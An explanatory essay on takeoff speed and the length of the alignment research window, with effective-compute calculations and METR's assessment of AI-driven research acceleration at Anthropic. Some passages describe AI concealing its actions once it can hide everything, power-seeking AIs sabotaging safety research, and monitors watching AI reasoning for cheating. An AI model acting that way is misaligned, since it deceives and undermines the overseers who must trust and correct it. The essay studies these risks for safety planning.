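# How Takeoff Speed Determines the Length of the Alignment Research Window

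## What the window is and what takeoff speed means

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what people ask, as they mean it. Alignment researchers study how training shapes an AI's motives and build oversight and monitoring to catch AIs with bad ones. Some plans for safe AI rely on AI systems to do much of this research. These plans need AIs that are good enough at research to help a great deal but not yet powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. The alignment research window, or the window for short, is the period when both conditions hold.

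The alignment research window opens when AI reaches the useful threshold, the level at which it starts to speed up alignment research substantially. The window closes when AI reaches the danger threshold, the level at which a misaligned or misused AI could cause a catastrophe. The window's length therefore depends on how fast capabilities climb from the first threshold to the second. Most of the debate about that pace uses the term takeoff speed, which means how fast AI capabilities rise from roughly human level in research to far above it.

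### The sweet spot

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith states the idea most clearly in *AI for AI safety* (2025), which describes a "sweet spot" of AI development that meets two conditions. First, the most advanced AIs are capable enough to radically improve how society handles the alignment problem, if their developers can get them to do that work. Second, given the countermeasures people have put in place, any attempt by these AIs to disempower humanity would have at most a trivial chance of success.

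The sweet spot Carlsmith describes nearly coincides with the window, but it may start earlier and end later. It may start earlier because he also counts help other than alignment research, such as securing computer networks against rogue AIs or helping rival developers agree on limits. He notes that AI might become useful for coordination at a lower level of capability than alignment research requires. The sweet spot may end later because he asks only whether the AIs themselves could take control, while the window's danger threshold also covers people who misuse AI. That threshold depends on the surrounding world as well as on the AI, since better defences raise it, and AI labour can help build them.

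Carlsmith uses two feedback loops to explain why the zone matters. In the capabilities loop, AI systems do research that makes the next AI systems more capable. In the safety loop, AI systems that people can already use safely do research that makes it safe to use more capable ones. By default, capabilities research will receive enormous amounts of fast AI labour. If alignment research has to stay at human speed, Carlsmith expects AI to outgrow human control quickly, unless developers hold back for a long time.

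The sweet spot is most useful in practice for deciding when to pause. If developers can delay for only so long, the timing matters. A pause before the useful threshold gives time to human researchers alone, and a pause after the danger threshold means working beside AIs that could already take over. During a pause between the two, AI can do the research. Carlsmith is careful with this argument because the amount of restraint available may not be fixed. An early pause could give governments and companies the practice that makes a later one possible. He adds that people who race to the brink while promising to stop at the last second are hard to believe.

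By late 2026, leaders of AI companies were proposing something of this kind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, wrote that developers must slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention has time to keep up. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for a series of shared limits on capability. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone.

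Carlsmith is not sure that anyone will benefit from a sweet spot. AIs may become dangerous no later than they become useful, in which case there would be no window. Developers may fail to get useful safety work from AIs that are capable of it. Or the sweet spot may exist, but the frontier may pass through it too fast for anyone to use it, and this risk depends on takeoff speed. In the comments under the essay, a reader objected to treating capability as a single line with a safe range marked on it, because the most capable AI a company could safely deploy if it did everything right may be very different from the most capable one it could safely deploy given how companies really work. Carlsmith agreed that he had given up some subtlety for simplicity, and the two thresholds are a similar simplification.

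### From the intelligence explosion to slow takeoff

The expectation that AI would improve very fast after reaching human level goes back to the first years of computing. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The mathematician I. J. Good described a mechanism in 1959 and named it the "intelligence explosion" in a 1965 paper. He imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good wrote that the original machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

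Good thought the explosion unquestionable. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treated it as a quantitative question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asking how much further improvement an AI gains from the effort it puts into improving AI. He introduced the question with the example of the first nuclear pile, which Enrico Fermi started up in Chicago in 1942. A pile's reaction depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons to which one neutron leads. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is above 1. Fermi's pile ran at a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, which left ample time to shut it down. Its output grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, had reached the same *k* on their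 own, output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky said he was not arguing by analogy, but the nuclear pile illustrates the difference between whether a loop of self-improvement sustains itself and how long each round takes. An AI that rewrites its own software, or that buys or steals time on existing computers, does not have to wait for new chip factories. Yudkowsky argued that the returns from such short cycles could produce a "hard takeoff", in which the AI gains a decisive lead before anyone can react.

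Nick Bostrom, in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), sorted the possibilities by the clock. The reading guide *Superintelligence 6* gives Bostrom's three classes for the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability: a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom writes the speed as a ratio:

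rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected effort to rise, first because human-level AI would attract money and then because the AI would reach what he calls crossover, the point at which it supplies most of the effort itself. He also expected recalcitrance to fall, and concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not exclude a slow one.

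The guide's author did not find the argument convincing and especially doubted that crossover lies close to human level. For example, suppose Google makes web search 10% faster and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. The company then saves 0.05% of its working time, so its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. A tool can therefore contribute to its own development for a long time before anyone notices explosive growth.

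*Takeoff Speeds* (2018), an essay by Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, makes the best-known case for slow takeoff. It defines takeoff as slow if there is a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Output that grows by 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. On the slow view, the economy goes through a period of unprecedented growth before the growth rate reaches 100% a year.

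The test assumes that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that already transforms the world. Replying to the essay in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky granted that every invention has precursors but denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology has close to 95% of the effect. Chimpanzees, for example, have most of the biological equipment of a human brain but have not developed comparable technology. Christiano had anticipated this example, arguing that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers will select AI for it. Yudkowsky thought the example still proved that a small change in design can open up a huge range of abilities at once, whatever the selection was for. He added that some effects have their own thresholds. For example, an AI will behave well while it can hide only 95% of what it is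 doing, but may stop once it can hide everything.

Neither side could produce measurements showing how effort translates into ability and ability into effect, so their disagreement depends largely on which historical cases one considers typical. The exchange also exposes a weakness in the economic test. In Yudkowsky's central scenario, growth stays near 5% a year until everybody dies. AI could therefore cross the danger threshold and close the window without any warning in the output figures.

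### How long "slow" is

"Slow" has changed meaning since Bostrom. He classed a takeoff of a few years as moderate, but most later writing calls it slow. In Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, AI goes from being able to do 20% of jobs to being able to do all of them in about three years. The blog Astral Codex Ten compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous but still steep. Christiano's test allows a similar pace, since a four-year doubling and the one-year doubling after it fit into five years.

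Takeoff speed can also be measured by progress in physical technology. Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* measures this by how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries and robotics would make in each calendar year once AI can do all of their scientists' intellectual work. On the fast view, AI first improves itself for some months with little outward sign, then produces centuries' worth of technology within months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, the feedback loop also has to run through factories and robots, so the change is visible earlier and takes longer, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Many people who worry little about AI expect neither, and think that automated science will speed research up modestly or merely keep it from stagnating.

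A slow takeoff also doesn't have to be far away. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports that Christiano now sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. He thinks no current approach has better than even odds of letting people control such a system. The hope is that the window will be long enough for AIs to find the solution during the intelligence explosion.

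If a slow and a fast takeoff reach superintelligence on the same day, the slow one puts more capable AI into the world beforehand, because its progress has to start sooner. In the fast takeoff, capability stays low until shortly before that day. Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous because the two sides don't agree on a fixed date for superintelligence. In his picture, capability in the slow takeoff starts to rise a little before the fast one peaks, and it peaks later. In both pictures, a slow takeoff gives people more time with capable AI before superintelligence arrives.

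### Who does the research, and on what

That longer time changes the work itself, as alignment researcher Buck Shlegeris explained in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022). In a fast takeoff, the danger that AI takes over never looks much more obvious than it did in 2022. Few people who aren't already worried about it will work on it, so those who are have to do most of the alignment research that ever gets done. They can proceed as in any other technical field, by choosing a problem and trying to solve it.

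In a slow takeoff, many alignment problems first appear in commercial systems that are too weak to threaten anyone's survival. Companies then have their own reasons to fix these problems, and far more people work on them. Shlegeris compares early research to "a weird collaboration across time" with these later, more numerous colleagues, who may be less cautious. The early researchers' task is to predict which problems the later ones will neglect, and this requires understanding how people will behave as much as how AI systems will.

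Shlegeris had changed his mind for this reason about particular techniques, such as debate, in which AIs argue against each other to help a human judge, and the use of current AIs to help evaluate the next ones. He had thought these proposals needed someone to champion them, but came to think that ordinary developers would adopt the simple versions anyway. Later evidence supports him on this point. Carlsmith's list of what AIs already did in 2025 includes evaluating outputs during training and watching other AIs' written reasoning for signs of cheating. This evidence is little help in predicting how steeply capabilities will rise from here, because a long period of useful weak systems could still end in a jump.

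Takeoff speed also determines how much developers can learn from their mistakes. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, gives the example of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules. Developers today find a jailbreak and patch it in the next version. In a fast takeoff, they might have to fix every such vulnerability before release, because the system could soon be too powerful to modify safely. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* argues that people who expect a slower takeoff should put more effort into steering governments and companies and less into getting every technical detail right in advance.

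### A scale for AI progress

Most models of takeoff measure AI progress in effective compute, which is the amount of computation used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A new algorithm that reaches the same performance with half the computation doubles effective compute, just as buying twice as many chips would.

OpenAI's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) calculates the growth in effective compute between 2012 and 2018. The computation in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and algorithms became about 25 times as efficient, so effective compute rose 7.5-million-fold. In orders of magnitude (factors of ten), which add when the factors are multiplied, computation grew by about 5.5 and efficiency by about 1.4, for a total of about 6.9. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate of seven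 orders of magnitude from computation and more than four from algorithms over ten years.

The scale has known faults. Effective compute always refers to some measure of performance, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out, and a different measure can give a different answer. A common choice is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan notes that this loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning stage, where models learn, among other things, to write code and solve scientific problems. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's economic effects, adds that an algorithm may cut the compute needed by a factor of two in a small training run and a factor of ten in a large one, and that progress may be faster at reducing the compute needed for existing abilities than at creating new ones.

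Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the more basic objection that no existing measure of AI capability works like a thermometer, where each degree means the same amount of extra heat. An order of magnitude of effective compute is a definite quantity, but it may bring a large gain in ability at one point on the scale and a small gain at another. *GATE* still uses this scale, partly because leading AI companies plan with it.

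## The window's length as capability distance divided by speed

The window lasts as long as AI takes to climb from the useful threshold to the danger threshold. Let *a* be capability on a logarithmic scale, such as orders of magnitude of effective compute, and let *v*(*a*) be the speed of progress at capability level *a*. A small step d*a* takes a time of d*a*/*v*(*a*), and all the steps between the thresholds add up to the length of the window:

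window length = ∫ d*a* / *v*(*a*), from the useful threshold to the danger threshold

At constant speed, the integral reduces to distance divided by speed. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) applies this relation to the time in his takeoff model between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. In his simplest calculation, the two levels are four orders of magnitude of effective compute apart, and the effective compute in the largest training run grows by half an order of magnitude a year, so the interval lasts eight years. That speed is the sum of the growth rates of software efficiency, computation per dollar and spending.

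### Working the sum

If the thresholds are three orders of magnitude apart in effective compute, and effective compute grows by one order of magnitude (tenfold) a year, the window lasts 36 months. At twice that speed it lasts 18 months, and at ten times that speed 3.6 months. Because the scale is logarithmic, steady exponential growth counts as constant speed, and twice the speed means hundredfold growth a year.

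Tenfold a year is close to the recent pace. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, combines estimates that the computing power available to AI developers doubles every seven months and that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halves every eight. At those rates, effective compute doubles about every 3.7 months, or grows a little over ninefold a year, and growth of three orders of magnitude takes about 37 months. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which alone gives a range of 29 to 47 months for the same growth. The estimate for computing power describes the world's total capacity, which need not grow at the same rate as the largest training runs.

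AI development may already be speeding up. An independent monitoring group found in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). If development were twice as fast across the whole capability gap, the window would be half as long.

When speed varies, the slow stretches contribute most to the window's length. Suppose AI covers the first of the three orders of magnitude at a speed of one a year, the second at two a year and the third at ten a year. These stretches take 12, 6 and 1.2 months, for a total of 19.2 months. Averaging the three speeds gives 4.3 orders of magnitude a year and a window of only 8.3 months. This is too short because the average gives each stretch equal weight, even though AI spends 12 of the 19.2 months in the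 slowest.

Extra distance therefore adds more time at the start of the window than at the end. If developers learned to get useful alignment work from AIs one order of magnitude weaker, and progress at that level also ran at one order of magnitude a year, the window would be a year longer. Using better defences to raise the danger threshold by one order of magnitude would add about five weeks. A week late in the window may still yield more research than an early one, because the AIs doing the work are more capable.

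### Distance is a guess

Capability has no agreed unit, so nobody can measure the distance between the thresholds. Davidson's best guess for his own interval is four orders of magnitude, but he finds anything from one to eight plausible. At half an order of magnitude a year, crossing it would take between 2 and 16 years.

Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives some of the reasoning behind the guess. Judging by brain size and neuron number, less than one order of magnitude of compute separates dumb humans from smart ones, which suggests a small gap. But AI could already write better essays than some people, so the comparison with humans may be misleading. GPT-4 used about two orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-3, and the improvement seems smaller than the step from doing 20% of jobs to doing all of them, which suggests a gap of more than two orders of magnitude.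 These arguments are so loose that we can hardly use them to distinguish a gap of three orders of magnitude from one of five, a difference of two years if compute grows tenfold a year.

The window's thresholds are even harder to place, because neither is a share of economic tasks. Davidson calls his starting point of 20% fairly arbitrary. He thinks AI able to replace all human cognitive work could very likely disempower humanity permanently, which would put the danger threshold at or before the end of his interval. But his framework cannot predict when AI will become superhuman at deception or persuasion, and these abilities might make an AI dangerous long before it could do every job.

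A distance that is large on one scale can disappear on another. OpenAI's models GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports these figures from Kaplan's post about measures for pacing AI development. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning. Anyone who tracked loss alone would have seen no movement towards either threshold between GPT-4o and o3.

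Measured speed also depends on the scale. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index began to grow 90% faster in April 2024. The research organisation METR uses a different scale, which measures the longest tasks AI agents can complete reliably by the time human professionals need for them. Progress on that scale sped up by 40% in October 2024. A gap that would have taken 36 months to close at the old pace would take about 19 months if progress were 90% faster and about 26 months if it were 40% faster.

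### Why the window tends to close faster once it opens

The relation is harder to use because the thresholds and the speed are not independent. Much of what makes an AI useful for alignment research also makes it useful for capabilities research, since researchers in both fields write and debug code, design experiments, interpret results and look for new ideas. An AI good enough at these tasks to triple the pace of alignment research will probably arrive at about the same time as one that greatly speeds up capabilities research. Superintelligence might then be only years or months away. The AI that opens the window therefore also tends to raise *v*, which makes the window close sooner.

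This coupling makes automated alignment research both a reason for hope and a risky thing to depend on. People who already expected AI to accelerate capabilities research should become more optimistic when they learn that it could do alignment research too. Those who had considered neither possibility should not necessarily become more optimistic, because they also learn that dangerous capabilities could arrive sooner. And a plan that needs a large speed-up of alignment research can succeed only in a period when developers have little time to notice and correct a mistake.

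Davidson's modelling gives an idea of how much the coupling could matter. It includes three estimates of the time needed to cover the same distance, four orders of magnitude. The eight-year estimate leaves out AI's own contribution by assuming that people use the systems only for demonstrations. Modelling human investment more carefully lengthens the time to about 12 years. Also letting AI automate parts of research and the wider economy shortens it to about five.

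If AI speeds up capabilities research and alignment research equally, alignment research will be exactly as far along when AI reaches the danger threshold as it would have been without AI help. Suppose that AI makes both run three times as fast from the moment the window opens. A 36-month window shrinks to 12 months, and in those 12 months alignment researchers make as much progress as they would have made in 36 months without AI. If AI makes both run ten times as fast, the window lasts 3.6 months and they again make 36 months' worth of progress. In both cases, governments have less time to react than they would have had without the speed-up.

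AI help improves alignment's position only if it speeds up alignment research more than capabilities research. If AI makes alignment research six times as fast and capabilities research three times as fast, the 12-month window yields 72 months' worth of alignment progress. If alignment research runs only 1.5 times as fast, the window yields 18 months' worth, and alignment ends up further behind than it would have been without AI help.

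Distance and speed also both depend on how hard advanced AI is to build. If it is easy, Davidson expects a shorter distance, because the distance cannot exceed the total effective compute still needed. He also expects a faster crossing, because the largest training run would still be using a small share of the world's AI chips when the crossing began, and developers could quickly add many more. Short distances and high speeds therefore tend to occur together, which makes very short windows more likely than separate estimates of the two would suggest.

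### What can break the coupling

In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith worries that AI will gain the abilities needed to automate capabilities research much earlier than those needed for safety work. Lermen attributes this to capabilities research having clear scores for an AI to train against. When SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, came out in 2024, the strongest publicly reported model solved about 20% of them, and by early 2026 several models solved more than 85%. Researchers have no comparable score for whether a model is honest or will accept correction. They also have to settle conceptual questions, such as what a system should do when the people instructing it disagree. In a comment under *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith agreed that capabilities research may well be inherently easier to automate.

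Automation already works in the parts of alignment research where results can be scored. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten known failures that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure. Its human comparison group had 28 researchers, each with at least a year of technical safety experience and a paper on the relevant failure. The paper cautions that its results may not extend to open-ended research that people find hard to supervise. The capability level at which AI becomes useful may therefore be much lower for repairing known faults than for discovering whether a new kind of AI has hidden motives.

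*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives a reason to expect that harder work to start late. Researchers cannot directly measure whether a very advanced AI is aligned, so they have to study stand-ins for alignment. Mistakes in AI-written research are likely to be harder to find than mistakes in human research, partly because there will be so much of it and because errors in one result will be connected to errors in others. This research could convince developers that a badly misaligned AI is safe, even if no AI had tried to deceive them. So an AI could be capable of good alignment research for some time before anyone could rely on the results.

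The order could also favour alignment. If capabilities progress came mainly from larger training runs, extra research labour would raise *v* only a little, but alignment researchers could still use it to build tests and look for faults. The comparison therefore depends partly on how much compute limits capabilities research.

The coupling also depends on elicitation, which means drawing out abilities a model already has. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Apollo Research, 2025) gives low and high forecasts for three benchmarks, depending on how much work goes into the prompts, tools and surrounding software that turn a model into an agent. A developer who builds good tools for alignment work can lower the useful threshold without training a stronger model, but general improvements in tools also help capabilities researchers and may make the model more dangerous. Elicitation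 could also fail only for alignment work. Carlsmith considers power-seeking AIs that sabotage safety research while doing their capabilities work properly. The window would then appear open while *v* rose and alignment research got little help.

Finally, developers decide how much AI labour to spend on each field. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that, for 13–20 July 2026, safety work used about 6% of its compute for AI research and development, while AI-driven research and development used about 12%. These shares of compute do not measure how much of the AI labour went to alignment. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company would expect the numbers to shift if developers coordinated on pace.

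*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer who can give safety research more compute by taking it from capabilities research or from customers. Either choice speeds up alignment, but only taking compute from capabilities research lowers *v*. In one version of the model, full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Moving compute from customers to safety, mostly early on, cuts this to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers the risk by at most one more percentage point. But the model assumes that more safety compute produces knowledge that reduces the danger, which may not hold if people cannot check AI-written alignment research.

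Moving compute between the fields also requires a way to tell them apart. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a definition for use in limits on capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield think the boundary is too fuzzy to sort every activity by its real effect, and they would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let work that speeds up AI progress escape the limit. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) shows how large a shift such limits might involve, using illustrative figures in which capabilities research takes 66% of a company's compute without pacing and 20% with it.

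The estimates of the window's length here and below assume no deliberate slowdown, which would lower *v* directly. Faisal reports some restraint already. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by six weeks in late November 2026, and Amodei has proposed a waiting period before developers use a newly trained frontier model for AI research. Such a rule would loosen the coupling if it let alignment researchers use the model in the meantime. A delay of fixed length matters most when progress is fast. A complete six-week halt during the window would add about 4% to a 36-month window and nearly 40% to a 3.6-month one.

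## How much AI already speeds up capabilities research

AI can shorten the window long before it takes over AI research. If people still make every important decision but AI writes their code, the next model arrives sooner and the speed *v* rises. Even partial help can produce a research speed-up of two, meaning that AI progress runs twice as fast as it would without AI assistance. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 case that automated research posed very little risk of catastrophe, and criticised it for missing the possibility of a substantial acceleration before full automation, the point at which AI can do every research task as well as people.

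### From faster coding to faster research

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the gain to a whole process when only part of it speeds up. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and AI makes coding 8 times faster. Coding then takes a sixteenth of the original total time and their other work still takes half, so the whole job takes nine-sixteenths as long. Research is therefore about 1.8 times faster. Even if coding took no time, research would only be twice as fast.

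The law assumes that each piece of research needs as much code as it did before. When code takes less time to write, researchers can use more of it, for example by running five versions of an experiment instead of one, and they seem to have done so. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer produced 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as earlier. If coding had been half of the work and each piece of research had still needed the same amount of code, code output could at most have doubled.

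Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what the eightfold rise in code output implies for a researcher's total output. The note gives Kwa's personal view, and some colleagues disagree with it. Its simplest model multiplies the square root of code output by the square root of other work, which gives the two equal weight. If code output rises eightfold and other work stays the same, total output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

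Kwa then varied the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one research input can replace another. If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers soon have all they can use and spend their time elsewhere, so only an enormous speed-up of coding could have produced 8 times as much. If code is a good replacement, researchers code most of the day and a smaller speed-up is enough. Kwa's equations give almost the same total in either case:

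| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Speed-up of the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |

The eightfold figure is the weak point, and Anthropic itself calls it "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". AI tends to write longer code for the same job. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa's central estimate for this effect is 1.8, which leaves 4.4 times as much real code and a researcher speed-up of about 2.1. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush raised a less favourable case, in which AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it is nearly worthless. The speed-up is then about 1.6. Kwa still thinks about 2.5 is a reasonable central estimate, excluding any help AI gives with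 work other than coding.

Faster researchers speed up research by a smaller factor, because they also need experiment compute, the computation on which they test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If compute stays the same, researchers must become 2.8 times faster to make software progress about 1.8 times faster, and 3.5 times faster to double its pace. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold speed-up is a demanding standard, because AI must be as useful as having all technical staff do everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking. When he wrote the post, Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AIs had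 achieved this.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence about the overall pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff, worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR's staff did not try Anthropic's unreleased models themselves.

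Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and a speedup near 1.3x or 3x would not have surprised them.

The evidence that METR could publish uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa notes that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable choices, such as a different assumption about how task difficulty varies, give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most fit the data about equally well. A research window that would last 36 months at the old pace would last about 33 months if progress were 1.1 times as fast and about 12 months if it were 2.9 times as fast.

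The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case 1.4 could be the misleading figure. The estimate also depends on the starting period, because Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025.

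Newer, unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change in the rate of progress. They raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and make it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, and otherwise continued at its old rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that public models alone could support that reading.

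A faster pace could have causes other than AI. METR is confident that training compute did not grow fast enough to explain it. It thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%. This figure is a subjective guess, and Anthropic staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

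If AI supplies only 80% of the increase in the rate of progress, it speeds up research by less than the headline figure. When progress runs at twice the old rate, progress without AI would run at 1.2 times the old rate, so the speed-up from AI is 2 divided by 1.2, or about 1.7. For the estimate of 1.4, the same calculation gives 1.3.

Tadepalli thinks that even 80% is too high. A company whose researchers speed up has a strong incentive to give them more experiment compute, since they would otherwise run out of computers to test their ideas on. If Anthropic expanded this compute in proportion to the speedup, part of the acceleration that METR credits to AI came from extra chips, and AI's share falls below half. The window shrinks by the same amount whichever cause is responsible, but the cause affects how long the acceleration can continue, because a company can shift chips to research only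 until it has none left to shift.

Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers cannot see key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose where the redactions mattered, which makes its judgement more credible than a company's statement about itself. But the published benchmark analysis is compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to a near tripling, so anyone who accepts the estimate of a doubling is largely trusting METR's judgement.

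Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety, so METR's assessment offers no independent support for the company's figure for the share that goes to safety.

Anthropic's estimate of how much AI speeds up its research rose quickly during 2026. In April it described the acceleration as well short of a doubling. In the public version of an August document, it said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator in that version. In its stock market filing that autumn, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, which requires a doubling that AI has plausibly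 caused.

AI seems to have started speeding up capabilities research before it posed a high risk of catastrophe. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thinks those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If the alignment research window is already open, part of it is passing while AI speeds up capabilities research.

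### Other measures of AI's contribution

Anthropic also tracks how much of its AI research and development AI performs. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that, by this measure, Claude led more than 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

If AI-led work took no human time and all other work continued at its old speed, Amdahl's law implies that automating 26% of research time would make research 1.35 times faster. Automating 50% would make it twice as fast, 90% ten times and 95% twenty times. Most of the gain comes near full automation, when each further increase removes a large part of the remaining human work. The share of AI-led work could therefore rise steadily for a long time before the pace of research jumped. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research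 by mid-2027 and plausibly approaches full automation by the end of that year. This is a bold extrapolation from a few months of data, and the tasks that people hand over last may be the hardest.

OpenAI's figures, published in September 2026, show that among the heaviest tenth of users, spending on internal coding agents rose from around $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. This shows that researchers find the agents worth running, but it is poor evidence of how much they speed up research, since the company could have spent seven times as much for a small improvement in results.

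Self-reports are even less reliable. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents reported a median threefold increase in speed, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. They estimated that AI had multiplied this value by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected it to do so by 2.5 in March 2027. METR gives reasons to think these estimates are too high. In its early-2025 trial, open-source developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those developers had little experience with the tools, unlike researchers at AI companies now, but their error is a reason to be cautious about self-reports.

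METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because both groups used AI, the gain over working without it could be considerably larger. However, the experiment covered a single task with a clear score, the kind on which AI does best.

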